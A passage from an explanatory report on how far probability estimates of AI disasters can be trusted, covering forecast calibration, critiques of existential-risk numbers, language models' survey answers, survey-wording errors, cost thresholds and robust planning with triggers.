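| $10 million | 40% | 5% |
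| $100 million | 4% | 3% |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 2% |

Risk A is more likely than Risk B to cause a loss of $10 million, but B is 20 times as likely as A to cause a loss of $1 billion. B is therefore the greater danger to a company that could absorb the smaller loss but not the larger one. A matrix with one cell for each risk could easily hide this.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a framework for fuller analysis, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which uses simulation to express cyber risks in monetary terms. Some researchers propose combining it with Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one event depends on others. An analyst can then represent a failure at one company as raising the chance of failure at every other company that uses the same AI model.

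## How far can these estimates be trusted, and how should decisions use them?

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and the true chance of each is 3%. On average three of them will happen, but the chance of seeing at most one is

0.97^100 + 100 × 0.03 × 0.97^99 ≈ 4.8% + 14.7% ≈ 19.5%

So the forecaster will look well calibrated about one time in five despite understating every risk by a factor of three. Distinguishing a 1% risk from a 3% risk, with no more than a 5% chance of error either way, takes over 500 independent forecasts, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.3% takes over 5,000. Someone who forecasts the billion-dollar AI incident once a year would need more than 500 years to make enough forecasts for the first comparison.

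Large errors show up sooner. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. But nobody has a list of 300 comparable AI catastrophes. Researchers can score forecasts of smaller events instead, but this helps only if skill carries over to the large ones. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views of long-run risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites an analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive. The experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

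### The case against using the numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past frequencies, a reliable theory or a good track record.

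Reference classes and theory both help astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. For extinction from AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but these provide little evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. No theory answers these questions either, so forecasters rely on judgment. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

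Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters to show that track records can't settle such disagreements. One always states the true probability. The other does too, except that it states 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the two forecast different events, it takes around 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance that the logarithmic score ranks the better forecaster first, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

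Those figures depend heavily on the set-up. The two forecasters differ on only 1% of events, and luck on the other 99% hides the difference. If both forecast the same events, and all the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 1%, about 1,400 forecasts are enough to tell them apart with the logarithmic score. Such overestimates can therefore be detected in principle, but 1,400 is still far more forecasts than anyone will collect about AI disasters, so the practical conclusion stands.

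Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Their argument from scoring is weaker. They say an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range because the logarithmic score penalizes a forecast of zero so heavily, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the best answer is the mean. For example, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should report about 5%.

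They also argue on political grounds that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their risk estimates. For this reason, they leave aside why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restricting AI development and say that doing so would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

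*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, defends numerical risk estimates against critics. It argues that everyone who debates policy makes forecasts, and that a word like "negligible" hides how much people disagree. Numbers also let readers follow a changing situation. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. However, that question had a clear answer within months, whereas nobody would be left to score a forecast of human extinction if it came true.

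Numbers can also expose contradictions, including one in an example from *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. In the example, a person puts the risk from AI at about one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, after which they would raise the risk to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already a risk of one in 100,000, ten times their original estimate. Nobody could have noticed this contradiction if the person had only called the risk "very unlikely".

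The quality of an estimate also depends on how it was produced. In 2020 S. J. Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox evaluated ten methods that researchers had used to quantify existential hazards. They judged each on its rigour, treatment of uncertainty, practicality for researchers with few resources, and usefulness for communication and policy. They found no single best method, but complained that people working on existential risk often repeat figures from poor applications of a method when better estimates are possible. Seth Baum, a risk analyst, replied the same year that the easier methods tend to give worse results, so better estimates usually take more work. He added that only some decisions require the probability, and that analysts should focus on informing real decisions.

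### Agreement among language models

Researchers' disagreement might matter less if another group of forecasters agreed. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used a question from a survey of AI researchers to ask 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

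| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | 10% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

The models' agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right. Averaging many estimates cancels the errors that differ between them, but not those they share. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, averaging all 241 estimates would be no more accurate than averaging two independent ones. Language models learn from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgments, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

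More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. This pattern is harder to explain as simple repetition of training text. More capable models may estimate the danger more accurately, or their estimates may reflect more of what worried people have written. The study can't separate these explanations. It also used a single prompt in English, and the question has no end date, so no number of safe years could prove an answer wrong.

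### What a percentage refers to

The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that when it asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of other unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

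Readers can also misinterpret an answer, as happened with the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 2025 report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI can outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. But the survey had asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of events. The blog post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (titotal) explains how this forecast of a vote differs from the probability that the scenario will happen.

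Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also thinks that 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 20% will choose it anyway if it doesn't. The expected vote is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The institute scores the question by squared error, so this expert should answer 36%, not 23%. On the same assumptions, an expert who answers 23% believes that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. If the expert expects 10% of panelists to choose wrongly in either case, an answer of 23% implies a 16% chance of rapid progress. An expert who misread the question may have given their own probability. titotal reports that at least one superforecaster admitted to doing that.

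The institute corrected the wording in its announcement of the results, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended asking about the vote, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, whereas anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. It also said that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which is plausible, since this was one of 18 questions. But it was among the few about AI progress as a whole, so people were especially likely to quote it. titotal would ask experts directly for their own probability and add separate, scorable questions about the vote.

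### When the exact probability doesn't matter

Suppose a $50 million safeguard would halve the loss from a $10 billion disaster. It saves $5 billion if the disaster happens, so on average it pays for itself if the probability of the disaster during the safeguard's lifetime is above

$50 million ÷ $5 billion = 1%

Two experts who put the risk at 2% and 20% disagree by a factor of ten, but both have reason to adopt the safeguard. If their estimates were 0.5% and 0.001%, both would have reason to reject it. More precision is useful only if it could move an estimate across the threshold at which the safeguard becomes worthwhile. In his newsletter, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, quotes a researcher who recommends working out such thresholds first, because people in policy discussions care about the probability of doom mainly as a guide to how much they should give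 up to reduce it.

The threshold also depends on how well the safeguard works. If it reduced the loss by a tenth instead of half, it would be worthwhile only if the probability of disaster were above 5%. We can't learn how effective a safeguard is from a forecast of the disaster alone, and for AI even the risk without safeguards is hard to estimate. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions, as another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out. It is therefore hard to separate protection against disaster from ordinary product development.

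### Expected value, ranges and robust plans

The threshold is less help when it falls in the middle of the estimates. Suppose the three experts from the earlier example give the same estimates for the $10 billion disaster: 0.1%, 1% and 10%, with a mean of 3.7%. If the company thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the safeguard saves $185 million on average and costs $50 million, so the company should buy it by expected value. Finding out which expert is right would change that decision only if the 0.1% estimate was correct, in which case the company would skip the safeguard and avoid a net loss of $45 million. Since the chance of that is one in three, the research is worth at most $15 million, and less if it delays the safeguard.

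Expected value depends on the probabilities used to weight the outcomes. It also treats a loss that bankrupts a company as just a larger version of one it can absorb. For extreme losses, it can justify a safeguard at probabilities too small for anyone to judge. If the possible loss were $100 trillion, a $50 million safeguard that halved it would break even at a probability of one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* uses a larger probability. It calls for urgent research and precautionary measures if there is even a 1% chance that people will develop, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive. It leaves open which measures to take, so it is not by itself a case for stopping AI development.

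The company could instead keep the whole range, from 0.1% to 10%, without weighting the experts. It should then buy the safeguard if the safeguard is worth its cost at every probability in the range, and refuse if it is worth its cost at none. Here the safeguard is worth its cost at only some of the probabilities, so the company can't decide from the range alone. It could add a rule, such as planning for the highest probability, but then whoever gives the most alarming estimate determines the decision. Ranges also tend to be too narrow, so a range that seems to give a clear answer may leave out the true value.

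Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out at RAND in 2003, starts from the plan instead of the forecast. Analysts simulate a plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and change it to do better in them. They often compare plans by regret, or how much worse a plan does than the best available plan for the same future. In the simple case below, the company can also spend $10 million on preparations and the other $40 million only if it sees a warning sign. The sign appears only when the risk is 10%. If it comes late, the safeguard reduces the loss by 40% instead of half. Costs are in millions of dollars and include the expected loss.

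| Plan | Cost at 0.1% risk | Cost at 1% | Cost at 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 450 |
| Install now | 55 | 100 | 550 | 45 |
| Prepare, warning in time | 20 | 110 | 550 | 10 |
| Prepare, warning late | 20 | 110 | 650 | 100 |

Doing nothing could cost the company $450 million more than the best plan. Preparing and waiting has the smallest regret if the warning comes in time, but installing the safeguard now is better if the warning might be late. The company can reach these conclusions without deciding how likely each risk is.

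Analysts who compare plans by regret still have to decide which risks to include, which is itself a judgment about probability. Leaving out the 10% case as far-fetched would give doing nothing zero regret, while including every imaginable disaster might mean paying for protection against all of them. Adding another possible plan can also change the ranking, because regret is measured against the best plan available. And analysts cannot simulate a future that none of them has thought of.

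### RAND's advice on triggers

Sarma and colleagues apply similar ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They advise planners to use forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for, much as defence planners prepare for a war without first agreeing on its probability. Some investments, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems, are useful in nearly every scenario. Others make sense only if AGI comes soon, and planners should say so and review them as evidence arrives.

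They recommend concrete triggers for those reviews. Planners who assume that AGI is far off should reconsider if AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's report that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026 can't show how close the second trigger is, because "led" and "substantially automated" may not mean the same thing. People need to agree on a trigger's definition before the figures are published.

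The right kind of trigger depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on a model's demonstrated capabilities, even before its release, and help for workers on observed effects such as job losses. But they would set up retraining and unemployment support programmes beforehand, because these take years to build. They also warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Experts dispute what milestones mean, and the best response depends on circumstances that planners can't foresee.

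If a trigger leads only to a review, an organisation subject to assumption drag can hold the review, explain the new evidence away and keep its plan. An organisation can choose between a review and a committed action partly by how much harm a false alarm would do. The company in the example could commit now to paying the remaining $40 million when the warning appears, since paying it unnecessarily would do little harm compared with starting late. It would need more discussion before withdrawing a product that its customers depend on.

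Preparation has costs too, and Sarma and colleagues note that the argument from catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending. They also concede that if AGI arrives within a few years, many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready.

Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the report's text, as its authors disclose. People set the direction, made the substantive judgments and checked every reference. The checks were necessary because the drafts contained wrong dates, misattributed quotations and papers that did not exist. The authors saw no sign that such errors biased the analysis in one direction, but they remained alert to blind spots the models might share. Since the report summarises published work, its advice is not independent evidence that the forecasts behind it are right.
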